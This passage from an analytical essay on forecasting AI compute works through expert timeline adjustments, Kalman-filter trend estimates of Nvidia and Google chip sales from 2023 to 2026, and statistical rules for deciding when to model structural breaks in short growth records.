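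LEAP's forecast of private funding for AI looks low as well. Bazir reports the forecast as $260 billion by 2030, double the $130 billion of 2024. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March 2026.

The question closest to research labour is about hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. The median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires until 2040. Some panel members blamed AI for the low share, and others blamed the state of the economy.

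The panel would be more useful here if it asked directly about chip sales in H100-equivalents and about staff numbers at named companies. Outsiders estimate both at least once a year, so the institute could also use them as test questions.

### Judgement on top of a model

The AI Futures Project publishes both the output of its AI Futures model and the changes each author makes to it, so readers can see how judgement altered the forecast. The model forecasts capabilities, but it takes compute and research labour as inputs.

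In December 2025 the model, with Eli Lifland's parameters, gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. Lifland moved that to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown errors and because a shortage of data might slow progress. When an earlier model predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, Lifland had also preferred a later date, 2030, which had since come to look more realistic.

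AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Lifland's median earlier, to mid-2030, because new AI systems were completing longer tasks than expected. Within four months, the data had cancelled out the allowance for unknown errors. This does not prove that the allowance was a mistake, because a model can have errors in either direction and the milestone had not yet been reached.

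In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had added new ways to estimate progress in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but the model's input series dated from December. Brendan Halstead called these inputs somewhat rough and had become more optimistic about investment in AI since December. He still lowered the probability of automated coding by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, because of other possible delays and unknown errors.

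Changing the input series would have been better, because anyone could then have compared Halstead's expected path of compute with later data. An adjustment to the final date combines the view on investment with every other reason for doubt, so even when the actual date is known, nobody will be able to tell which part was right.

Halstead handled another gap more explicitly. The model does not allow for AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which could shorten the time between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Halstead capped that time at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, and gave the four options equal probability. The numbers are guesses, but a reader who disagrees can replace them.

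The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. Some authors had been assuming that no government would slow AI down, while the model's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for that possibility. From then on, all the authors assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. This made their dates comparable, but someone planning for the real world has to add a separate estimate of how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how long it would last.

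In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

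The forecasters kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters then judged that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

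The filtered result is less certain than its precise date suggests. It takes the 1.7x as given, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. It also relies on simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and the authors could not establish why the model had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also thought forecasters should have reacted months earlier to the companies' reports about their own pace.

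The update changed the outlook for research labour, because AI systems that speed up research add to the supply of labour without any increase in staff. It did not forecast a faster supply of chips.

### From opinions to a distribution

Forecasters can combine their answers about whether, when and how much growth will change into one forecast. The example below uses invented probabilities to forecast growth in yearly chip sales over the next two years.

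| Regime | Probability | Growth a year | Increase over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 50% | 2.5x | 6.25x |
| Money or power runs short | 35% | 1.5x | 2.25x |
| Investment accelerates | 15% | 4x | 16x |

The mean is 0.5 × 6.25 + 0.35 × 2.25 + 0.15 × 16, or about 6.3x. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 5.0x, and the median is 6.25x. The mean is the best single forecast when the penalty is squared error, the geometric mean when it is squared error on the logarithmic scale, and the median when it is absolute error.

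None of the three shows the 35% chance that sales will grow only 2.25x. A bank that lends against data centres cares mostly about that case. A company that would lose its customers if it ran short of chips cares more about the 15% chance of 16x. If being one unit short costs nine times as much as having one unit idle, the cheapest plan is to provide for the 90th percentile, which is 16x here. If both errors cost the same, the cheapest plan is to provide for the median. A forecaster doesn't know each reader's costs, and readers who are given only "about 6x" can't choose the percentile that suits them.

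The table assumes that each regime begins immediately, but the experts' answers about timing can be used to include later starts. If half of the 35% probability is assigned to a slowdown that starts only after a year, the increase in that case is 2.5 × 1.5, or 3.75x, and the overall mean rises to about 6.6x. The Bayesian models with future breaks do the same calculation for every possible date, but take the probabilities from past regimes instead of from experts.

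The forecast also needs to include noise within each regime. With random shocks of 0.2 a quarter, as in the earlier examples, sales after two years will typically be within a factor of 1.8 of what the regime's growth rate implies. The forecaster can divide the possible outcomes at 3.75x and 10x, which are halfway between the regimes on a logarithmic scale. Noise then moves some probability from the middle to the ends, leaving 38% for less than 3.75x, 40% for 3.75x to 10x, and 22% for more than 10x.

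The forecaster can update these probabilities as data arrive. If sales grow 1.6x in the first year, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the slow regime from 35% to 55% and lowers that of continued 2.5x growth from 50% to 43%. The probability of the fast regime falls to 2%. One slow year is good evidence against acceleration, but it is not enough to tell whether the old growth rate has ended.

### Scoring the forecast later

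A forecast in this form can be graded if the forecaster fixes the details in advance. These include the data series (for example, Epoch AI's estimate of quarterly chip sales in H100-equivalents), the first and last quarters, and the date of the data release that will be used for grading, since Epoch revises its estimates.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade the forecast. Each of the three ranges counts as 1 if the outcome fell in it and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong range. The last column is for a rival forecaster who trusts the trend and gives the middle range 90% and the others 5% each.

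| Increase over two years | Forecast with noise | Its score if this happens | Rival's score if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.75x | 38% | 0.60 | 1.72 |
| 3.75x to 10x | 40% | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| More than 10x | 22% | 0.91 | 1.72 |

The rival scores much better if growth stays near its recent rate. Over many such forecasts, the rival has the better average score only if the outcome falls in the middle range at least about two-thirds of the time. An expert who wants the lowest average score does best to report honest probabilities, because any exaggeration raises their expected score.

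One result cannot show which forecaster has better judgement, since an outcome with a 22% chance happens more than one time in five. New forecasts every quarter would give more results, but two-year forecasts made three months apart depend on mostly the same events, so eight of them give little more information than one or two. Experts can build a record faster if they also forecast the next quarter, and if they forecast chip sales, company spending and staff numbers separately.

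## Temporary shock or lasting change? The chip sales of 2023 to 2026

Forecasters who update their chip sales forecasts every quarter have to decide how much each surprise should change the growth rate they expect. This is hard for AI chips because the sales record is short and includes an extraordinary year. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3x a year since 2022. In October, it estimated about 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023. It added that signs of further slowing were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations.

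Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the starting date, because the slower growth was already in the January data. The totals in the January table grew 2.6x a year, from 0.92 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch's January trend line also included 2022 and 2023, so the surge made it steeper.

Epoch also revises its past figures. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%, mainly because it now assumed that Google moves to new chips faster. Its estimate of the number of chips rose only 5%. In March, after Amazon disclosed some volumes, Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. That removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 4% of the total computing power in the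 January table.

Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, so the table below uses its January estimates for Nvidia alone.

| Quarter | Nvidia's sales (thousand H100-equivalents) | Change on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | – |
| Q3 2022 | 74 | 4% |
| Q4 2022 | 77 | 4% |
| Q1 2023 | 92 | 19% |
| Q2 2023 | 212 | 131% |
| Q3 2023 | 343 | 62% |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | 31% |
| Q1 2024 | 571 | 27% |
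| Q2 2024 | 682 | 19% |
| Q3 2024 | 832 | 22% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238 | 49% |
| Q1 2025 | 1,699 | 37% |
| Q2 2025 | 1,897 | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373 | 25% |

### Three readings of the same record

On one reading, 2023 was a one-off surge on a steady trend. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, companies rushed to buy chips, and growth then returned to normal from a higher level. The table fits this fairly well. Steady growth of 6x a year would mean a 57% rise every quarter, but Nvidia's sales rose 131% in one quarter and by less in each of the next four. An older Epoch AI estimate, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, also supports this reading. That average included the surge, so growth before 2023 was probably slower, and 2.5x a year is not slow by comparison.

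Another reading is that growth has slowed for good and may slow further, as one would expect when spending approaches what companies can afford. The sales record is weak evidence for this because it contains almost no normal growth from before the surge to compare with today's. Nvidia's sales barely rose in 2022.

The third reading is a product cycle, in which sales of computing power speed up while a new chip generation replaces the old one and then slow down. Hopper, the H100's generation, rose from 42% of the computing power Nvidia sold in late 2022 to 87% by the second quarter of 2023. Its successor, Blackwell, rose from 41% in late 2024 to 87% two quarters later. Nvidia sold about 1.21 million chips in both the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but a larger share of newer chips gave the second quarter's sales 37% more computing power.

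A product cycle explains the ups and downs since 2024 better than it explains 2023, when Hopper's arrival and the rush after ChatGPT happened together. The cycle's timing in the data also depends partly on Epoch's assumptions, because Nvidia reports revenue and Epoch estimates how much of it came from each chip generation.

All three readings currently support a central forecast near 2.5x a year, but they imply different responses to a weak quarter. If the trend is steady, the forecast should hardly change. If growth is slowing for good, the forecast should fall. If a new chip generation is about to arrive, sales should rebound.

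### Separating trend from shock

The local linear trend is a standard model for dividing a surprise between temporary and lasting changes. Let y be the logarithm of quarterly sales, L their underlying level and B their underlying growth per quarter, or slope:

y(t) = L(t) + e(t)

L(t) = L(t−1) + B(t−1) + u(t)

B(t) = B(t−1) + v(t)

A shock e, such as a late shipment or an estimation error, affects only one quarter. A shock u permanently changes the level but not the growth rate. On the surge reading, 2023 was a shock of this kind. A shock v changes the growth rate from then on, so a large one is a structural break. If e and v are always zero, the model reduces to the random walk with drift.

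Nobody observes L or B directly. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates them again each quarter in four steps:

1. Forecast this quarter's sales as L(t−1) + B(t−1), using last quarter's estimates.
2. Subtract the forecast from actual sales to get the surprise.
3. Add a share a of the surprise to the forecast, which gives the new level.
4. Add a share k of the surprise to the old slope, which gives the new slope.

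The filter calculates the two shares, called gains, from the uncertainty in its own estimates:

a = variance of the level forecast / variance of the surprise

k = covariance of the errors in the level forecast and the slope / variance of the surprise

The covariance matters because an error in the slope estimate also causes an error in the next forecast of the level. If the slope estimate is too high, sales will tend to fall below the forecast, so a shortfall is evidence that the estimate is too high. When e is large compared with the other shocks, the variance of the surprise is high and both gains are small.

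The gains settle down after enough quarters, and the slope gain then has a simple form:

k = typical change in the growth rate per quarter / typical size of a surprise

Both quantities are standard deviations, so interpreting a weak quarter with the filter requires an estimate of how much growth rates usually change.

### One weak quarter under two assumptions

Suppose sales have long grown 2.5x a year, or 0.23 a quarter in logs, and surprises are typically 0.2. A fifth of each surprise is temporary, so a is 0.8. One forecaster thinks growth rates rarely change and sets the typical change at 0.02 a quarter, equivalent to a break as large as the fall from 6x to 2.5x a year about once every 30 years. Another thinks they change often and sets it at 0.06, equivalent to such a break about every three and a half years. The slope gain is 0.1 for the first forecaster and 0.3 for the second.

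Sales were 100 last quarter. Both forecasters expect 126 this quarter, but actual sales are 103, a shortfall of 0.2 on the log scale. Both treat 0.16 of that shortfall as a lasting drop in the level of sales. The forecaster who thinks growth rates rarely change lowers their estimate of quarterly log growth from 0.23 to 0.21, and the other lowers it to 0.17.

| Forecast of quarterly sales | Before the weak quarter | Growth rates rarely change | Growth rates often change |
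|---|---|---|---|
| One year later | 316 | 248 | 212 |
| Two years later | 792 | 575 | 418 |
| Five years later | 12,500 | 7,200 | 3,200 |

After five years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than two, although both forecasters saw the same data and use the same model. Later quarters will show which was closer, but it may take a while. The next table gives the yearly growth each forecaster would expect, depending on what happens next.

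| What happens | Growth rates rarely change | Growth rates often change |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the weak quarter | 2.3x | 2.0x |
| The next quarter makes up all the lost sales | 2.5x | 2.6x |
| Three more quarters are equally weak | 1.8x | 1.3x |

In the last row, sales are growing only 1.13x a year. After a full year at that rate, the forecaster who thinks growth rates rarely change still expects 1.8x. That caution helps if the loss was temporary, because the forecast hardly changes.

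### Why the record cannot settle the assumption

The forecasters could try to estimate the typical change in growth from the record. Nineteen quarters give 18 quarterly changes, and the simplest evidence is the difference between average growth over the first nine and the last nine. Under the assumptions above, that difference is typically about 0.09 if growth rates rarely change and 0.16 if they often do. A difference of 0.11 is equally likely in both cases.

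A difference of 0.22, the full fall from 6x to 2.5x a year, would be about five times as likely if growth rates often change. A forecaster who started at 50% would then put the probability that they often change at 83%. But the chip record is weaker evidence than this example, because the fast growth lasted only about four quarters and came mostly in two of them. A few large shocks to the level of sales could have produced the same figures without any change in the underlying growth rate.

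Software will still choose a best-fitting value, but in short samples that value is often exactly zero even when the growth rate does change. Taken literally, a zero means that no run of weak quarters is evidence of a new growth rate. Forecasters therefore need to choose the value themselves, using longer records from other industries or experts' estimates of the probability of a break. For example, a 5% chance each quarter of a break of 0.22 implies a typical change of about 0.05, close to the higher assumption.

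The model also has no term for a product cycle, so the filter would register the slow quarters before a launch as a falling trend and the fast quarters after it as a rising one. Adding a term means estimating how long the cycle lasts, how strong it is and how quickly it fades, from a record that contains two complete launches.

### What economists did with March 2020

Economic forecasters faced a more extreme version of this problem when the pandemic began. Unemployment in the United States rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to nearly 15% in April, and a model that treated such a month as ordinary could produce absurd forecasts. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri addressed this in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2020). A VAR, or vector autoregression, forecasts several series from their recent values. Lenza and Primiceri kept the pandemic months in the data but let the model's shocks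 be much larger in those months, by estimated factors, and then shrink back towards their normal size. Dropping the months was acceptable for estimating the model's parameters, but it greatly understated the uncertainty of forecasts.

A forecaster can treat the chip surge in the same way. When Nvidia's sales rose 131% in the second quarter of 2023, a forecaster who expected growth of 2.5x a year would have seen a surprise of 0.61 in natural logs. With a slope gain of 0.3, the filter would raise expected growth to 5.2x a year. Suppose the forecaster instead assumes that shocks to the level were three times as large as usual that quarter, so that a typical surprise would be 0.6. The variance of the surprise is then nine times as high, the slope gain falls to a ninth, and expected growth rises only to 2.7x. That would have been too low for the following quarter, when sales rose 62%, but close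 for the four after it.

Unemployment came back down after the pandemic shock, but Nvidia's sales kept rising every quarter and never returned to their old path. The larger noise therefore belongs in the level equation, so that the forecast starts from the new, higher level.

It was also easier in 2020 to decide which quarters to model with larger noise, because the cause was obvious and most people expected lockdowns to end. The cause of the chip surge was clear in August 2023 too, but nobody knew whether AI companies would keep raising their orders at that pace. A forecaster who later decides that 2023 was exceptional is using information that nobody had at the time. Lenza and Primiceri's warning about overconfidence also applies here, because a forecast that excludes the surge data assigns almost no probability to another surge.

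### New chips and order books

When Epoch AI published its October estimate, Nvidia's accounts ended in July and included no sales of Rubin, the chip generation after Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) covers the next quarter, from August to October, when Rubin began production shipments and brought in nearly $20 billion. Data centre revenue rose 21% to $107.6 billion. That supports Epoch's suggestion of a lull between generations.

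Nvidia expects revenue to rise 12% in the following quarter, to $130 billion, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%. A forecaster who compares the reported quarters without adjusting for this would overestimate growth in that quarter and probably underestimate it in the one after.

Orders suggest that growth will continue at about the present rate. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, so part of it reflects longer contracts rather than larger yearly purchases. The company also raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028, from 70% to 75%. Analysts had expected 44% before the August forecast (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave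 its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

If computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.4x a year, revenue growth of 75% means the computing power sold grows about 2.45x, almost exactly the recent trend. The 44% revenue growth that analysts forecast would have meant 2.0x. Nvidia plans to raise some prices, which would make growth in computing power lower than 2.45x.

Nvidia's purchases are large enough to support its forecast. The analysts' figures imply revenue of about $396 billion in fiscal 2027, so growth of 75% would bring in at least $690 billion the following year. At the gross margin Nvidia expects, making the products would cost about 27% to 28% of that, or some $190 billion. Nvidia has already committed to buying $203 billion of supplies in that year. It could still end up with unsold stock, and it is helping to finance some of the demand for its products. Its guarantees include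 $105 billion of credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

Prices can show whether a slow quarter comes from weak demand or limited supply. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen around 30% since November because customers could not get newer models. Weak demand would have pushed rents down. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress expects new export controls on China to matter little because demand far exceeds supply. Kress has an interest in saying so, but the higher rents support her claim about demand. A fall in demand is therefore an unlikely explanation for any slowdown in early 2026. A slowdown could still be lasting, since suppliers may be unable to expand at 2.5x a year.

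### Google's chips and other measures

Sales of Google's chips can grow quickly while sales of Nvidia's grow slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips with it, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. If the whole market was selling about 7.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter by then, roughly what growth of 2.5x a year would have produced, Google's extra million alone raised total sales by about 13%, half the 26% a quarter that the trend requires.

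The doubling also partly reflects a product launch. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping the next version of Google's chip, so it would be a mistake to expect another doubling. As Google's share grows, Nvidia's launches affect total sales less, so a dip in the total would be harder to attribute to a lull at Nvidia alone.

The apparent timing of the surge can depend on the unit used to measure capacity. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6x. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on this finding, explains that the index behind it estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

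By this index, one GB300 (a Blackwell chip) equals eight H200s (late Hopper chips). Blackwell chips made up 73% of all agent capacity but only 50% of 8-bit computing power. Sales measured by agent capacity would therefore show a boom from Blackwell in 2025 and 2026, after growth in 8-bit sales had already slowed.

Growth in agent capacity is also about to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much of it as chips sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6x growth of the total. Epoch expects a Rubin chip to have about 2.2x the agent capacity of a GB300, after an eightfold gain in the previous step. The trend in agent capacity could therefore show a large break in 2027 even if 8-bit sales kept growing 2.5x a year. The 4.6x may also be somewhat too high, because a GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index implied in a test with the AI model Kimi K3.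 That would overstate the growth rate if only the newest chips fall short, but not if older chips fall short by the same proportion.

The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Companies can keep this up for a while by concentrating chips at fewer sites, so this growth is weak evidence about total computing capacity.

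Data centre construction is a better early indicator, because developers start buildings a year or more before chips go into them. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images and found that American developers started 8.4 gigawatts from July to September 2026, 28% less than in the spring but 55% more than a year earlier. They started another 4.6 gigawatts in October alone, and two more months like it would make the fourth quarter a record. The third-quarter drop may therefore not be the start of a new trend.

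A lasting change may still come. Nine states with 41% of planned American capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. But developers already have 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts in operation, so the pauses would mostly affect chip sales after 2027.

### What the next quarters would have to show

Rubin's arrival will help test whether the product cycle explains the growth in chip sales. Nvidia's sales of computing power doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell arrived. If Rubin has a similar effect, sales should about double between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Steady growth of 2.5x a year would instead raise sales 1.6x over those two quarters, and 1.5x a year would raise them 1.2x.

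The revenue figures suggest less than a doubling. In Epoch's January table, the dollar value of Nvidia's chip sales rose 38% during Blackwell's two quarters. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, and its forecast for the quarter to January, adjusted for the extra week, is about 25% higher. Rubin could provide more computing power per dollar than this suggests, and the forecast may be too low.

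A single good or bad year after the launch will not be enough to tell a temporary shock from a lasting change. From early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly log growth for all makers typically differed from its average by about 0.09, less than half the 0.2 in the examples above. At that level of noise, four quarters would normally be enough to tell growth of 2.5x a year from 1.5x. But a product cycle tends to push neighbouring quarters above or below the average together, and four quarters may cover only its fast or slow half.

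A forecaster can avoid this by comparing the same stage of successive launches. Hopper made up 42% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2022, and Blackwell made up 41% in the last quarter of 2024. Between those quarters, the computing power Nvidia sold grew 4.0x a year. The next comparison will be possible when Rubin reaches a similar share, perhaps in early 2027. Growth of about 2.5x a year since late 2024 would fit the view that the earlier 4.0x was a temporary surge after ChatGPT. Growth near 2x would be evidence that the trend is still slowing, especially if Google and the other makers did not grow enough to make up the difference.

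Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 provides a later check. If revenue grows 75% but much of that growth comes from higher prices, computing power sold will grow more slowly than 2.45x, and the slowdown won't be visible in the revenue figures alone. Epoch's first estimates of Rubin's share of sales may also change, as its estimates for Google and Amazon did, so a forecaster should run the comparison again after the next revision.

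## Do forecasts with a break beat forecasts without one?

If Rubin's arrival confirms that growth in chip sales slowed permanently after 2023, a forecaster still has to decide whether to discard the data from before the slowdown. Keeping those data biases the estimated growth rate towards its old value, but it also adds observations to a very short record.

### When to drop the old data

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, analysed this trade-off for regression models. The simplest case is estimating the current value of a single average, such as average quarterly log growth. Suppose the average changed by d at a known break date, with m₁ quarters of data before the break and m₂ after it, and each quarter has random noise with variance s².

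The average of the recent quarters has no bias, so its expected squared error comes only from noise:

new data only: s² / m₂

The average of all the quarters has less noise, but it is off by d times the share of old quarters:

all data: [d × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)]² + s² / (m₁ + m₂)

Using all the data is better when its error is the smaller of the two. Subtracting s²/(m₁ + m₂) from both sides and dividing by the squared share of old quarters gives a simple rule:

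keep the old data if d² < s² × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

The right-hand side is the variance of the measured difference between the old average and the new one. So the old data are worth keeping if the true change in growth is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. The rule holds at every horizon because future shocks add equally to the error of both forecasts.

When growth falls from 6x to 2.5x a year, d is 0.22 and d² is 0.048. With four quarters of data on each side of the break and noise of 0.2 a quarter, the limit is 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02. Because d² is above the limit, the forecaster should drop the old data. This lowers the typical error in the estimated growth rate from 0.13 to 0.10 a quarter, and the typical error in a two-year forecast from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 2.7.

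If the noise is 0.35, the limit rises to 0.061 and the forecaster should keep the old data, even though growth fell by almost half on the logarithmic scale. Keeping the old data reduces the typical error only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17. Dropping it is better when the noise is below about 0.31.

Smaller changes require far more data. A fall from 2.5x to 2.0x a year is a change of only 0.056 a quarter. With noise of 0.2, dropping the old data improves the forecast only with at least 26 quarters on each side of the break. With noise of 0.09, which is closer to recent chip sales, six quarters on each side are enough.

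The noise can also change at the break. If its variance was s₁² before and s₂² after, the same steps give:

keep the old data if d² < s₂²/m₂ + (2s₂² − s₁²)/m₁

Pesaran and Timmermann showed that data from before a break help forecasts most when the break is small, few observations have been made since, and the data became noisier after the break. If the old data were much noisier than the new data, the forecaster should drop them.

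Chip sales were much noisier before the slowdown. In Epoch AI's January figures for Nvidia, quarterly log growth typically differed from its average by 0.29 in 2023 and by 0.09 over the next seven quarters. With those values the right-hand side is negative, so d² always exceeds it. A forecaster who weights all quarters equally should therefore drop 2023 even if the underlying growth rate never changed. The 0.29 comes from only four quarters, but it would have to be about half as large to change the result.

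### When the forecaster has to estimate the date

The rule assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, calculated how large a break must be before modeling it improves forecasts when its date must also be estimated from the data. They measured the break's size as the change in growth divided by the typical error in estimating that change.

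If the break date is known, the threshold is 1, as in the rule above. If the date is estimated, the threshold is 1.95 for a break in the middle of the sample, 2.99 for one 15% of the way through and 1.18 for one 85% of the way through. Forecasters tend to date an early break too late, which discards good data. They tend to date a late break too early, which keeps a few old quarters in the sample and reduces the noise.

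The table converts these thresholds into growth rates for a series with 20 quarterly changes and noise of 0.2. If growth starts at 2.5x a year, it must fall to the rate shown before dropping the old data improves the forecast.

| Quarters before the break | Quarters after | Date known | Date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1.5x | 0.6x |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| 17 | 3 | 1.5x | 1.4x |

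When a break falls in the middle of the sample, dropping the data from before it improves the forecast after a moderate slowdown if the date is known, but only after a near halt if the date is unknown. Boot and Pick derived these thresholds for large samples, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for 20 quarters. In the example with four quarters on each side and noise of 0.2, the break measures 1.56 on their scale. At that size, a forecaster who knows the date should drop the old data, but one who has to estimate it should probably keep them.

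In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the true size of the break either. Boot and Pick's test therefore requires strong evidence that the break is above the threshold. If the date of the break is known, the test statistic must exceed 7.0 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 in an ordinary test for a break. If the date is estimated and falls in the middle of the sample, the statistic must exceed 16.7, compared with 8.85.

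In the example of ten quarters at 6x followed by ten at 2.5x, the statistic was 6.0, too low to pass either version of the test. But dropping the old data would still be right, even with an estimated break date, because the true break has a size of 2.5 on Boot and Pick's scale. Testing at the 5% level heavily favours keeping the old data, and a forecaster with outside evidence of a break, such as a new export ban, has good reason to accept a weaker statistical result.

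The forecaster can also avoid the choice by combining the two forecasts. If ζ is the square of the break's size on Boot and Pick's scale, the best weight for the forecast from all the data is:

1 / (1 + ζ)

With four quarters on each side of the break and noise of 0.2, ζ is 2.4, so the forecast from all the data gets 29% of the weight and the forecast from only the new data gets 71%. The combined forecast is growth of 2.9x a year, compared with 2.5x from the new data and 3.9x from all the data. In Boot and Pick's simulations, the combination was more accurate than using only the new data for nearly all break sizes and dates, but it was less accurate than ignoring the break when the break was small.

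### What happened in economic data

Boot and Pick tested for breaks that matter for the forecast in 130 monthly American economic and financial series, forecasting one month ahead from 1970 to 2015. Their test found such breaks in 10% of the samples with one forecasting model and 4% with another, while the standard test found breaks in 22% and 11%. Using their test instead of the standard one reduced the average squared error by 5% and 7%. These figures don't show how much modelling breaks improves forecasts compared with ignoring breaks altogether.

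After the 2008 financial crisis, the two tests found breaks about equally often. So the stricter test mostly filters out small or old breaks, and it would still detect a collapse in growth.

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared several forecasting models on 60 economic series and found breaks in the vast majority of the series. No model was consistently the best. Modelling the breaks formally was often important for good forecasts, but simple rolling windows often did well too. The lack of a consistent winner favours combining forecasts over choosing one for a series with as few observations as AI chip sales.

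### Breaks that have not happened yet

When the break has not happened yet, its date matters more than noise. In the earlier example, growth falls from 2.5x to 1.5x a year at an unknown point in a five-year forecast, and each year of error in the date changes the forecast by a factor of 1.67. If growth falls after three years, a forecast that ignores the break is 2.8 times too high, and one that assumes an immediate break is 4.6 times too low, even though it correctly predicts a slowdown.

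A forecast that assumes an immediate break is therefore more accurate than one that assumes no break only if the break comes in the first half of the forecast period. A forecast that assumes a break halfway through is too high or too low by at most a factor of 3.6.

The forecaster may also not know whether a break will happen. If a break would be equally likely to come at any time in the five years, assuming one halfway through gives a smaller average squared error on the logarithmic scale than assuming no break only when the probability of a break is above 50%. At 40%, the best single forecast by this measure assumes one year of slower growth, which gives a 59-fold total increase.

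### Four forecasts of AI compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or 11.5x a year. Four years later, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that this pace could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the world's AI compute as part of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress published in April 2025. That September, Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing capacity at AI companies.

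| Forecast | Direction | Date | Size | Compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018, if extended | Growth continued, but much more slowly | The trend had probably already broken | 14 times too high for GPT-4 | It is the trend |
| CSET, 2022 | Right about the 2012–2018 pace, wrong if it meant the pace of 2022 | The slowdown was about four years old | None given | Better than 11.5x a year, worse than 4x |
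| Dean, April 2025 | Right: fast growth continued | Main slowdown expected after 2027 | About a quarter too low for 2026 | Slightly worse |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Wrong so far | "Soon", with effects up to 2035 | Too low so far | Worse so far |

OpenAI measured a trend of 11.5x growth in compute a year, which becomes a forecast only if someone extends it. According to CSET, one of the largest models released in 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012. That is growth of 5.3x a year. At 11.5x a year, the increase would have been about 300 million times. Extending the 11.5x trend from GPT-3 overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of 14 and Grok 4's by a factor of about 190.

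Epoch AI later estimated that the trend in training compute broke around January 2018, a few months before OpenAI published, though the date could be off by more than a year in either direction. OpenAI's figure is the clearest of the four examples where expecting a break would have helped.

### CSET's three limits

Lohn and Musser expected growth in training compute to slow because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. They thought it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth of 11.5x a year. They were right, as training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year.

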